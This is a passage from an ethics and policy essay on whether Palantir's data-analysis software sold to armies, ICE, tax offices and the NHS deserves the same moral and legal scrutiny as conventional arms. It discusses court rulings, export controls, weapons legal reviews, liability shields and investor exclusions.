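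Better contracts would help reduce lock-in. An army could insist on owning its data, its data model and the connections to its data sources, and could invite new bids every few years. Those rules would be just as useful for aircraft parts. To measure lock-in in Maven's case, the Pentagon could also pay a rival to run one headquarters exercise on the same data and see how long the rival takes to get its system working.

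## Is it worse to sell the same software for war abroad and policing at home?

Palantir sells much the same software to armies, immigration agencies, tax offices and hospitals, and some critics find this combination more troubling than sales to any one of them. They fear that tools for finding enemies abroad will be used to search ordinary people's personal data at home.

### Why one platform suits them all

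Engineers integrate an army's records and a hospital's in much the same way, so one platform can serve both. Customers differ in the data they bring, in who may see it and in what they want to find out:

| Customer | Records it might join | What its staff want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Drone video, intercepted calls, positions of its own units | Where is the enemy, and which unit can strike? |
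| Immigration agency | Government files, commercial data, web pages | Where does this person live now? |
| Tax office | Tax returns, reports from employers and banks | Whose return doesn't match their income? |
| Hospital | Waiting lists, theatre bookings, staff rotas | Who can have an operation on Tuesday? |

Combining records about people can give users a power that no single database gave them. Suppose a tax office knows a man's employer but has an old address. A clinic has his current address, and a roadside camera has photographed his van on the same street every night. An officer who can see all three records knows where to find him at six in the morning, although nobody collected them for that purpose.

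A detective could always have found this out by phoning around. But if looking into each person took two days, ten detectives could cover only about 1,100 people a year, so they would have to choose whom to look into first. Software can search the records on everyone overnight, so the agency can decide whom to suspect afterwards.

### What Palantir does for ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has been a Palantir customer since 2014, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. The ImmigrationOS contract is meant to help the agency find people and manage the logistics of removing them. A newer Palantir app, ELITE, appeared on deportation officers' phones during an enforcement surge in Minneapolis last winter. Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ELITE compiles dossiers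 and lists of targets from government and other data, maps the targets' locations, and gives each a "confidence score" for how accurate the information is.

Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE is now standard on every deportation officer's phone. This undermines Qureshi's example of the company's restraint, which was its earlier withdrawal from work with ICE's deportation branch.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes ELITE more mildly, saying that it produces "normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and that nobody should use it as the principal basis for a legally significant decision. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) point out in *From Records to Raids* that this description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of AI systems, which face stricter oversight. But reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate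 that ICE also uses the app to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many immigrants live. The level of oversight should depend on how officers use the software, because a list of addresses that is harmless in one office can be used to plan a raid in another.

Even if the confidence scores were perfectly accurate, officers who visited 1,000 addresses with a score of 90% would go to about 100 where the person they wanted didn't live. The public doesn't know how accurate the scores are.

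ICE has kept adding to the data it shares with Palantir. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* that the agency plans to pay the data broker LexisNexis millions of dollars for records to feed into a Palantir system. ICE has also given the company voter data, according to Knutson (2026) in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*. The clearest abuse concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), a lawsuit by Democratic-led states revealed that ICE had obtained Medicaid data it should not have had and shared it with Palantir.

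Loftus also found that ICE hired more than 12,000 employees in a rush and gave some of them access to the ELITE app before it had finished checking their backgrounds. ICE never published a privacy assessment that the law requires. The agency is responsible for these failures, but a supplier that advertises its protection of civil liberties might be expected to notice them.

### Is there a master database?

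In June 2025 ten Democratic members of Congress wrote to Alex Karp about reports that Palantir employees were helping the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax office, build a single searchable database of taxpayers' records. In the letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), they accused the company of "enabling and profiting from serious violations of Federal law" by the Trump administration. They feared that the tax data would become part of a government-wide database, which they called a "surveillance nightmare", according to Nextgov's *Democrats press Palantir about reported creation of IRS ‘mega-database’* (2025).

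Palantir replied that it "is not building a master database", as uPolitics' *Democrats Demand Palantir Provide Details On Trump Administration’s Mega-Database Of Americans’ Information* reported. This is consistent with its statement to the Electronic Frontier Foundation that each customer's copy of the software is separate. The denial may well be true, but it only partly addresses the concern. The Medicaid data reached ICE because one part of the government obtained another's records, which didn't require a common database. If ten agencies each keep their own copy of the software and send one another files, an officer at any of them can see much the same information as an officer using a master database.

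The members of Congress accused the administration of breaking the law and Palantir of helping. *Right-Wing Aligned Tech Company Is Assisting Trump in Likely Mass Violations* (2025), from Senator Edward Markey's office, lists the Privacy Act and the laws that protect tax records as the laws at issue. A former Palantir employee, writing in Pirate Wires (2025), called the accusation empty because the members hadn't said which law Palantir was breaking. They hadn't, but an accusation of complicity can be sound even if the helper breaks no law.

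### A German court on joined records

The German states of Hesse and Hamburg passed laws that let their police combine and analyse data from many sources to prevent crime. Police in Hesse did so thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA, while police in Hamburg had not yet started. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) named Palantir as the software's supplier.

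In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (February 2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that both laws were unconstitutional. Germans have a right to "informational self-determination", roughly a right to decide who may know what about their private lives. The court held that the police intrude on this right once when they collect data and again when they analyse it automatically, because the analysis can produce knowledge that was not in any single record. The two laws set almost no limits on the data or the methods, so the police could build comprehensive profiles "with just one click" and could treat innocent people as suspects because someone had once recorded their details.

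The court didn't ban such software. It accepted that police have ever more data to handle and that automated analysis can find signs of serious crime that other methods would miss. But it required stronger justification for more intrusive analysis. For the most intrusive kind, police need facts that point to a specific danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the law limits the analysis to what officers could realistically have found by hand, though more slowly, it may be enough that they respect the purpose for which the data was collected.

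The court also judged the laws by what they allowed, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. That reasoning is a useful reply to vendors who say nobody currently uses their software in an alarming way. The court struck down Hamburg's law at once but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. For example, officers had to justify each analysis in writing and could not include data from phone taps.

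Lawmakers have done less than the court invited them to do. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, criticise them for making little use of the simplest way to reduce the intrusion, which is to limit the data that goes in. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the problem starts before any analysis, when police merge the records of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. GFF, the civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, has further complaints pending against the laws of Bavaria and Hesse.

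The ruling concerned the laws, not the supplier, so it would have applied equally to software the police had written themselves. It shows that joining records can be wrong in itself, but not that the vendor is to blame.

### How bad is it to be searched?

Most people in the records this software searches are neither combatants nor suspects. Just war theory protects civilians from deliberate attack, and police in a free country normally need a reason before they search someone. Software that searches everyone to find suspects reverses that order. People rarely learn that it has sorted them, so they usually can't correct a mistake or complain.

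Surveillance does a different kind of harm from weapons. Suppose a neighbour secretly opens your letters, reads them and reseals them. You lose nothing and never feel insulted, but most people would say he wrongs you. It is less clear that you are wronged when a computer scans your record and discards it in a millisecond without anybody reading it. The German court counted every use of a person's data in such an analysis as an interference, but treated some as more serious than others, which seems sensible.

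Being searched is also much less bad than being killed or maimed. Many people would think that no number of tax returns searched by software but never read by a person could be as bad as one child's death, though philosophers who simply add up harms would disagree. The harms are closer when a search leads to armed officers at the door, months in detention or deportation to a dangerous country.

Like policing software, military targeting software searches through innocent people. Maven's vision models examine every vehicle that a drone films, and Lavender sorted through the population of Gaza. A targeting mistake can kill a family, while a family that ICE raids by mistake can at least go to court. People who find such software sinister only when it is used in their own country may be giving their neighbours more weight than foreigners.

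Use at home is worse in one respect, because a government that can search the records of all its citizens can also search those of its opponents, and so damage the elections, newspapers and courts that are supposed to keep it in check. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Domestic Terrorism’*, reported that Palantir had researched ways of predicting protests for the US Army before it agreed to build ICE's platform, and asked whether its tools might now be used against dissent. The research is not evidence that ICE uses Palantir's software in this way, but joined records would make it easy to do so, and the people affected might not know.

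### The case for a capable state

Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who no longer runs the company, defends its work for ICE in a blog post. He criticises America's undignified treatment of immigrants, but says that a country has to enforce its borders and that people who dislike the law should change it. He also says that if Palantir refused, ICE would buy a more expensive system that worked less well and protected privacy less. *Pirate Wires* argues that Palantir is part of a badly needed upgrade of government technology, and that critics who accuse it of building a police state really object to the immigration laws.

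An effective state need not be authoritarian. Denmark's government knows a great deal about its citizens, but few people think of it as a tyranny. Slow, muddled records also hurt innocent people, for example when officers go to an address that the person they are looking for left years ago. An agency that can find the people it has good reason to deport has less excuse for stopping strangers in the street.

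But legislators often write strict laws assuming that nobody will enforce them perfectly. Drivers who support speed limits might feel differently about a fine for every moment they spend above the limit. Much better enforcement can therefore change what a law does without any vote in the legislature. The German court's comparison with what police could have found by hand is a good way to deal with this. The more the software adds to that, the more clearly elected lawmakers should have approved its use.

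Lonsdale's argument about the alternative is a version of the inconsequence argument, but its two halves support different conclusions. If a rival system would protect privacy less well, Palantir's refusal would harm immigrants. If it would also be less effective, as Lonsdale says, ICE would find fewer of them, which people who think the deportations are wrong would count as a benefit. Refusing would make a difference either way, so Palantir can't avoid asking whether the deportations are just.

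Defenders also emphasise that the software enforces permissions and logs what users do. Lonsdale says the founders designed audit trails that nobody could delete, so that senior officials could "watch the watchers", and hopes they are still in place. These logs help much less when senior officials themselves give improper orders, since the log mostly shows that their staff obeyed. Techdirt's *Palantir Workers Are Finally Noticing The Skulls On Their Caps*, a hostile commentary, quotes WIRED's account of an internal meeting at which a member of Palantir's privacy team said that a sufficiently malicious customer was "basically impossible to prevent at the moment", and that the company could only prove afterwards what had happened and take legal action.

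Another defence is that agencies already hold the data lawfully. The Medicaid case shows that this isn't always true. Even when it is, the purpose matters. Under German law, the police can generally use data for a new purpose only if they would be allowed to collect it again for that purpose. They could use a recording from a murder suspect's phone to help catch another murderer, but not to find shoplifters, because they aren't allowed to tap phones to investigate shoplifting.

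The most appealing defence of a platform with many uses comes from health care, because the tools that help ICE find people also help hospitals schedule operations. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that each English hospital trust controls the data in its own copy, and removes names and NHS numbers before sharing data nationally. NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) records an assurance that the platform's products don't process immigration or residency status. In England, patients' data stays with the health service, whereas in America ICE obtained Medicaid data. Palantir supplied software in both countries, so the difference comes mainly from what each government allowed.

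The NHS has still had trouble with oversight. In 2026 a health minister apologised because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, the official who oversees patient confidentiality, a wrong description of who could see identifiable patient data. NHS England's document mentioned NHS staff, but support staff could get access too, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). The minister said the mistake was only in the wording and that all access was time-limited and audited. That may be so, but an audit is a weak safeguard if the guardian doesn't know who has access.

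In November 2026 the UK government decided to let Palantir's NHS contract run until March 2029 instead of ending it in 2027. Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026), while Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". In *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, Stan (2026) quotes the health minister, James Frith, saying the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" on any single technology. Frith's argument was about lock-in, not Palantir's work for armies or ICE.

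### Rifles, tear gas and armoured vehicles

The worry that military equipment will be used at home is much older than Palantir. Conventional arms makers have long sold rifles and armoured vehicles to police as well as armies, and the Pentagon has given American police surplus vehicles that it bought to protect soldiers from mines in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tear gas is unusual because an international treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare but lets police use it on their own citizens.

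The usual standard for arms sales already covers sales for policing. A company does wrong if it sells tear gas to a government that is likely to use it against peaceful protesters, as British firms did in Hong Kong, whether or not it also supplies that government's army. The same is true of a company that sells software for finding dissidents. Whether the standard condemns sales to ICE depends on how much of the agency's work is unjust, and that dispute is more about immigration and due process than about software.

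But when software joins records, a search can affect everyone in them, including people who stayed at home, while rifles and tear gas affect the people in the street. Of the four sales, this objection applies to the standalone and the embedded software but to neither of the hardware sales, so it is an objection to the product and doesn't depend on the range of customers. ICE would have the same power over the same people if Palantir had never sold anything to an army.

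Companies like Palantir are not the only ones that help states sort their populations. In 1970 workers at the camera maker Polaroid protested because South Africa used its instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where black people could go. Polaroid eventually stopped selling there. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2008 to build the FBI's database of fingerprints and other biometric data. It also processed the 2011 census for England and Wales, and some people refused to fill in the form because the company made weapons. Helping a state sort its population is a different kind of wrong from arming it, but arms makers can do both.

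Having such a range of customers also creates a smaller problem, distrust. Piper (2025), in *Palantir and the rule of law*, warns that an increasingly suspicious public may reject useful civic applications, and that AI systems will struggle if people opt out of sharing their data. A patient who withholds records because of what Palantir does for ICE makes the NHS platform a little worse for other patients. A health service therefore has good reason to care who else its supplier sells to, just as the census protests gave Britain's statisticians good reason to care.

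Software firms also have less excuse than arms makers when equipment changes hands. The maker of a mine-resistant vehicle had no say when the Pentagon gave it to a police department. But a data platform can't search a new set of records until someone connects them, and the vendor's engineers often do that work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends that Palantir write permitted uses into its contracts, monitor what customers do and build technical limits into the software. A vendor could also ask for the legal basis of each new data source before connecting it, and refuse if the agency couldn't lawfully have collected the data for that purpose. An agency could still get around this check, but it would have to lie to the vendor.

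## Do law and regulation treat the two kinds of firm alike?

A vendor that asks for the legal basis of each new data source goes further than most laws require. Legal requirements matter morally because a firm can reasonably rely, to some extent, on other people's checks. A company that sells an unregulated herbal supplement, for example, has to find out for itself whether the product is safe, because it can't rely on a regulator's trials as a medicine company can. If governments check rifles and aircraft more carefully than software, software firms have to do more checking themselves.

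### Legal review before use

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, requires the states that have joined it to check new weapons against international law. Article 36 applies this duty to any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that a state studies, develops, buys or adopts. The duty falls on states, so neither a rifle maker nor a software vendor has to carry out the review. But a review can keep either firm's product off the battlefield, or limit where an army may use it.

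Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports that more than 170 states have joined the treaty, but experts know of fewer than 20 that review new weapons. The United States and Israel haven't joined but review weapons anyway, though the American government says it does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds every country.

Whether the article covers targeting software depends on what counts as a weapon, a means or a method. A weapon is something an army uses to attack, and the term usually includes parts the weapon needs to work, such as the sensor that guides a missile. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon system because it spots a rocket and fires at it in one continuous process. Maven is different because a person has to approve the target before anyone fires.

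A "means of warfare" is something broader. Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined it in 2003 as equipment that isn't a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Mine-clearing vehicles are an example. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that this should include some software, and proposes four criteria for deciding which:

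- Using it could lead the state to break international law.
- It is an integral part of important military decisions, such as targeting.
- It interprets or filters information so that people can act on it, and doesn't merely display it.
- The army intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

A camera that only shows live video fails the third criterion, and hospital scheduling software fails the fourth. Software that ranks possible targets for an officer seems to meet all four.

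Some governments have been more cautious about extending legal review beyond weapons. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, was "up for debate", and the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. There is good reason for this caution. Many things inform an attack, including weather forecasts, and if all of them needed a legal review, lawyers would have less time for the products most likely to kill the wrong people.

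Buchan would exclude software that maps terrain or helps ships and aircraft to navigate, but would include Lavender and the Gospel, even though a human makes the final decision, because they help people to identify what to attack. This seems right about Lavender, but the distinction is harder to apply to Maven, which shows maps, tracks fuel and ranks targets on the same screen. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja offer a way round this problem in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They suggest that lawyers ask whether international law regulates each function of a system, without first deciding what to call the whole product.

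American law treats the two kinds of firm more alike than it seems to. Pentagon purchasing rules require information systems as well as weapons to comply with the law of armed conflict, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. But the weapons reviews ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether the law bans that type of weapon. These questions suit a new bullet better than targeting software. Software that puts too many civilian lorries on its target list could pass all three, because it injures nobody itself and an officer can still reject the lorries.

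According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives the review because of an urgent military need. Decision support systems do not need this approval because a person makes the decision, even if that person has only 72 seconds to do so.

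Some people who know Maven well think it is a weapons system. Hvylya's *Absolutely a Weapons System*, which draws on Katrina Manson's reporting, takes its title from a four-star American general's verdict on Maven. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, agrees. People who operated older automated weapons spent weeks in special schools learning how the weapons fail, and she thinks soldiers who make lethal decisions with Maven should train in the same way. A bill published in June by the U.S. Senate (2026) would require the Pentagon to review AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons.

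Even a proper review would miss many problems. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass one, because the trouble in Gaza came less from their design than from how the army used them. A rifle that soldiers use to shoot prisoners could pass for the same reason. Unlike a rifle, though, software can change a great deal after its review. Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting system after its operators experimented with it. Assaad and Dorsey suggest that such a change calls for a fresh review. Buchan would also require one after any material change, but not the continuous review that some states and scholars want.

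Buchan's rule is manageable, but it works only if the lawyers hear about the change. The vendor writes the updates and often holds the best performance data, so it is well placed to tell them. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets sometimes stop this information from reaching the state. A vendor that hides its error rates and then cites its customer's legal review is like a drug company that hides its trial results and then cites the regulator's approval. In this respect, the weakness of the law gives software firms a stricter duty than rifle makers. They should report important changes and known failures to the army's lawyers without being asked.

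The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, wants to go much further. In the group's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are new international rules, and argues that people should be able to keep their personal data out of such systems. Moyes is right that hypothetical benefits to civilians shouldn't outweigh actual harm. But the evidence from Somalia and Iran doesn't show how much of the harm the software caused, and a complete halt would also stop an invaded country from using AI to help find the guns shelling its towns.

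### Who needs an export licence?

Export controls apply directly to companies, so they are a better test of whether the law treats the two kinds of firm alike. The best-known agreement is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. It covers eight kinds of conventional arms, from battle tanks and warships to rifles, and some of its rules extend to ammunition and parts. Governments must not allow an export if they know that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, and they must assess the risk of other serious abuses. The treaty doesn't list software. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and President Trump disowned the signature in 2019.

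National and EU lists matter more in practice, and they are much longer than the treaty's:

| Product | Arms Trade Treaty | EU rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military rifle or combat aircraft | Covered | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Parts made for a combat aircraft | Covered if they could be used to assemble one | Licence needed | Licence usually needed |
| Software specially designed for military command or targeting | Not listed | Licence needed | Licence usually needed |
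| Software that analyses intercepted communications | Not listed | Licence needed for some types | Licence needed for some types |
| General-purpose data platform | Not listed | Usually free to export, with exceptions for some military buyers | Usually free to export, with exceptions for some military buyers |

Finished military software mostly needs an export licence, as weapons do, despite the popular idea that only arms makers need one. The EU's military list includes software specially designed for command, communications, control and intelligence. Governments that apply the list have to consider whether the buyer might use the software for repression at home or to break the laws of war, as they would for rifles. The US Munitions List covers similar systems, so a product like Maven would almost certainly need US permission before it went to a foreign army.

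American rules also control "defense services", which include helping foreigners use military equipment on the list. An engineer who helps a foreign army run controlled targeting software needs authorisation, as does a technician who helps a foreign air force maintain its fighters. The law may therefore control the embedded sale more closely than the other software sale.

The gap in export controls is further down the table, among general-purpose products. A foreign army could buy an ordinary data platform, of the kind that banks use, and have its own programmers connect the drone feeds and write rules for ranking targets. It could then have something like Maven without any official having considered whether it should. A platform that runs on the vendor's own computers may get even less official attention, because the US Commerce Department has advised that letting foreign customers use uncontrolled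 software or computing power over the internet isn't in itself an export of the software. Ordinary cloud storage, such as Microsoft sold to the Israeli military, isn't on the munitions lists either.

Governments sometimes regulate software that earlier rules missed. In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export, except to Canada, certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial pictures. Maven's vision models do a similar task, but the rule was narrow and came more than two years after those models were deployed in Somalia.

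Civilian pick-up trucks also cross borders without an arms licence, and militias in many countries have bolted machine guns onto them. But the truck maker usually doesn't know which truck will carry a gun, whereas a company that sells a data platform to a defence ministry knows its customer and can ask what data will go in. When no official has assessed the sale, the vendor should ask the questions a licensing officer would have asked, and turn the sale down if the answers are bad enough. A conventional arms maker should ask them too, but officials also review its sales.

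Sales at home do not need an export licence, so neither Lockheed's F-35s for the US Air Force nor Palantir's software for the Army and ICE gets the outside scrutiny that licensing involves.

### The shield for gun makers

American law singles out the gun industry, not the software industry, for special treatment. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over harm that criminals do with their products. According to the text in GovInfo's *Title 15*, Congress wanted to protect Americans' access to guns and to stop a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" from expanding liability in ways that legislators never intended.

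The US Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shields makers of firearms, ammunition and their parts from some lawsuits, as Everytown Law's *Is Your Lawsuit a Qualified Civil Liability Action* explains. It doesn't cover fighter jets or software. A rifle maker therefore has a protection that Lockheed and Palantir lack. Comparing software firms with "arms makers" in general hides this difference.

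The most important exception to this shield, according to the Congressional Research Service, allows a lawsuit if the company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and this caused the victim's injuries. Mexico tried to use it against American gun makers, arguing that they had aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers. It said they knowingly supplied crooked dealers, refused to take precautions, and designed and advertised guns to appeal to cartels.

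The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against gun makers in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the makers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and that Mexico hadn't plausibly shown that the makers even knew which dealers were breaking the law. She treated the makers' failure to take more precautions as mere inaction, and noted that law-abiding people may also like military-style rifles with Spanish names. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) calls the decision correct and quotes her conclusion that a manufacturer isn't an accomplice to every "unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to control. The ruling left some room for better-supported claims, as Just Security stressed in its headline, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*.

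Kagan's reasons would help a firm like Palantir much less than they helped Smith & Wesson, because Palantir often deals directly with the agency that uses its software. Mexico had compared the gun makers to a drug company that American courts convicted in the 1940s of conspiring with a doctor. The doctor kept ordering unreasonably large quantities, which the company encouraged with discounts. Kagan thought the comparison failed because Mexico hadn't named the dealers. A vendor that kept expanding its contract with a police force it knew to be torturing people would look much more like the drug company.

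But it is often unclear what counts as inaction. *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, gives the example of a driver who fails to brake and hits a pedestrian. Failing to brake sounds like inaction, but most people would say that the driver ran someone over. The comment argues that companies benefit from this ambiguity because they can present each new sale as the continuation of an old routine. A software vendor could describe renewals the same way, but morally each renewal is a new decision.

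Congress may widen the protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a bill from June, would rewrite the definitions in the 2005 law and make courts dismiss lawsuits already under way.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The most important recent lawsuit for software firms concerned Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, said that Cisco had helped build the Golden Shield, a system for tracking them online. They alleged that Cisco promised in its marketing to help with the campaign against them, that engineers in California designed and kept upgrading the system, and that officials used information from it while torturing people. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

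They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a law of 1789 that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts over breaches of international law. Since 1980 lower courts had allowed some lawsuits over torture and other abuses. On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ended this by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). The majority held that courts may not create any new claims under the statute, which leaves at most three that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Because victims cannot sue a torturer under the statute, they cannot sue a company for helping him. The court also held that a separate law, which lets victims sue people who "subject" them to torture, doesn't cover those who only assist.

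Justice Amy Coney Barrett's main reason was that Congress, not judges, should decide who can sue, especially when a case could damage relations with another country. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, saying the court had overruled its own 2004 precedent without admitting it. She thought judges could consider foreign policy case by case. In this case the US government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China hadn't objected to the lawsuit, though it had objected to an earlier one. She also doubted that these lawsuits were a burden, since foreigners had brought only about 300 in the statute's history up to 2022, and 52 had succeeded.

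Sotomayor's points about this lawsuit are strong, though Barrett is right that Congress could write a clearer law. The dispute was about who may sue, and the court didn't decide whether Cisco had done anything wrong, so the ruling doesn't prove a firm's innocence. Cisco didn't dispute at this stage that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting.

Although the case was about surveillance technology, the ruling protects every kind of company. Victims of a massacre that a government carried out with American rifles or helicopters would now face the same obstacle. Two other protections apply to both kinds of firm. Since 1988 American military contractors have had a defence against claims about faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts have also dismissed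 claims that arise from combat. Relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis system, and lost in 1992. Aegis was an early decision support system, so this kind of protection covered such systems long before Palantir existed.

Judges still disagree about how far these protections go. The first may protect Palantir less than Lockheed, because the government writes detailed specifications for a fighter jet but often buys commercial software ready-made. In 2016 Palantir won its case against the Army by arguing that it had a commercial product to sell.

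Both kinds of supplier can also face criminal proceedings outside the United States. Dutch judges convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. In 2021 French judges placed Amesys, a company that had sold internet surveillance equipment to Libya under Muammar Gaddafi, under formal investigation for complicity in torture. But such cases are rare and take many years.

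In lawsuits, the law doesn't favour software firms over other military suppliers. But the absence of these lawsuits does more damage in the case of software, because lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents. People can often identify a bomb's maker from its fragments, but the family of a man killed by a missile has almost no way to learn that software marked his car. Even Central Command said it couldn't tell whether AI had played a part in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A software vendor that is serious about accountability should therefore press its customers to keep their logs and show them to independent investigators, which a bomb maker has less need to do.

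### Duties that no court enforces

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should respect human rights, whatever it sells and whatever its own government allows. A company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses that are directly linked to its products through a customer, even if it hasn't contributed to them. This means looking for such risks in advance, using whatever influence it has over the customer and, if that fails, considering ending the relationship.

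The principles treat rifles and software alike, but they set higher expectations for suppliers with more influence, such as aircraft makers and software hosts. Microsoft's partial withdrawal from its work for the Israeli military is roughly what the principles recommend, though it came late.

Companies can ignore all this without breaking the law, and arms makers often have. Amnesty International asked 22 of them in 2019 how they met their responsibilities. Fourteen didn't reply, and Amnesty thought none of the others gave an adequate explanation. Companies often answer that the government licensed the sale. A UN working group on business and human rights rejected this in 2022, saying that a licence doesn't replace a company's own checks.

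The EU made some of these checks compulsory in a 2024 directive, which it has since weakened. The directive does little to regulate how customers use a product, and it excludes the distribution of weapons and other controlled goods once a government has authorised their export. This exemption applies equally to missile makers and vendors of controlled military software, so it gives neither a special reason to hold itself to a higher standard than the other.

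### What investors exclude

Some large investors refuse to own shares in companies whose products or conduct they consider unethical. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, excluded Lockheed Martin in 2005 because of cluster munitions, and later also cited its work on nuclear weapons. In 2021 Norway added a rule against investing in companies that sell weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war. In 2022 the fund used this rule to exclude AviChina, a Chinese aircraft maker, because of its sales to Myanmar.

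A rule about selling "weapons" may not cover targeting software. The wording is narrower than that of Article 36, which also covers means and methods of warfare, so a vendor could accept everything Buchan says about Lavender and still deny that it sells weapons. But the Norwegian fund also has a general rule against companies that contribute to serious violations of people's rights in war. In August 2025 it used that rule to exclude Caterpillar, because Israeli forces had destroyed Palestinian property with the company's bulldozers. Since the general rule can apply to a bulldozer maker, it can also apply to a software firm.

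Another Norwegian investor, Storebrand, has reached that conclusion about Palantir. In October 2024 it said it had sold its shares, worth about $24 million, because the company's work for Israel might connect Storebrand to violations of humanitarian law and human rights. It mentioned software for predictive policing in the occupied Palestinian territories, and said Palantir hadn't answered its questions. Storebrand was concerned with what the customer might be doing with the software, so it didn't have to decide whether the software was a weapon.

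An investor can act on weaker evidence than a court would need, since it is only declining to invest. But it still needs some evidence, and Storebrand had much less on Palantir than the Norwegian fund had on AviChina, because Palantir doesn't name the programmes it supports in Israel, whereas the purpose of a combat aircraft is clear. If investors give silent companies the benefit of the doubt, secrecy becomes profitable, so it seems reasonable to treat a refusal to answer as a reason to sell, though not as proof of wrongdoing.

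Software firms are also harder to exclude because more money is at stake. At the end of 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned shares in Palantir but not in Lockheed. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The government had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, whose cloud services Israel uses. The fund had held no Lockheed shares for twenty years, but these three companies made up a far larger part of its portfolio than any arms maker ever had.
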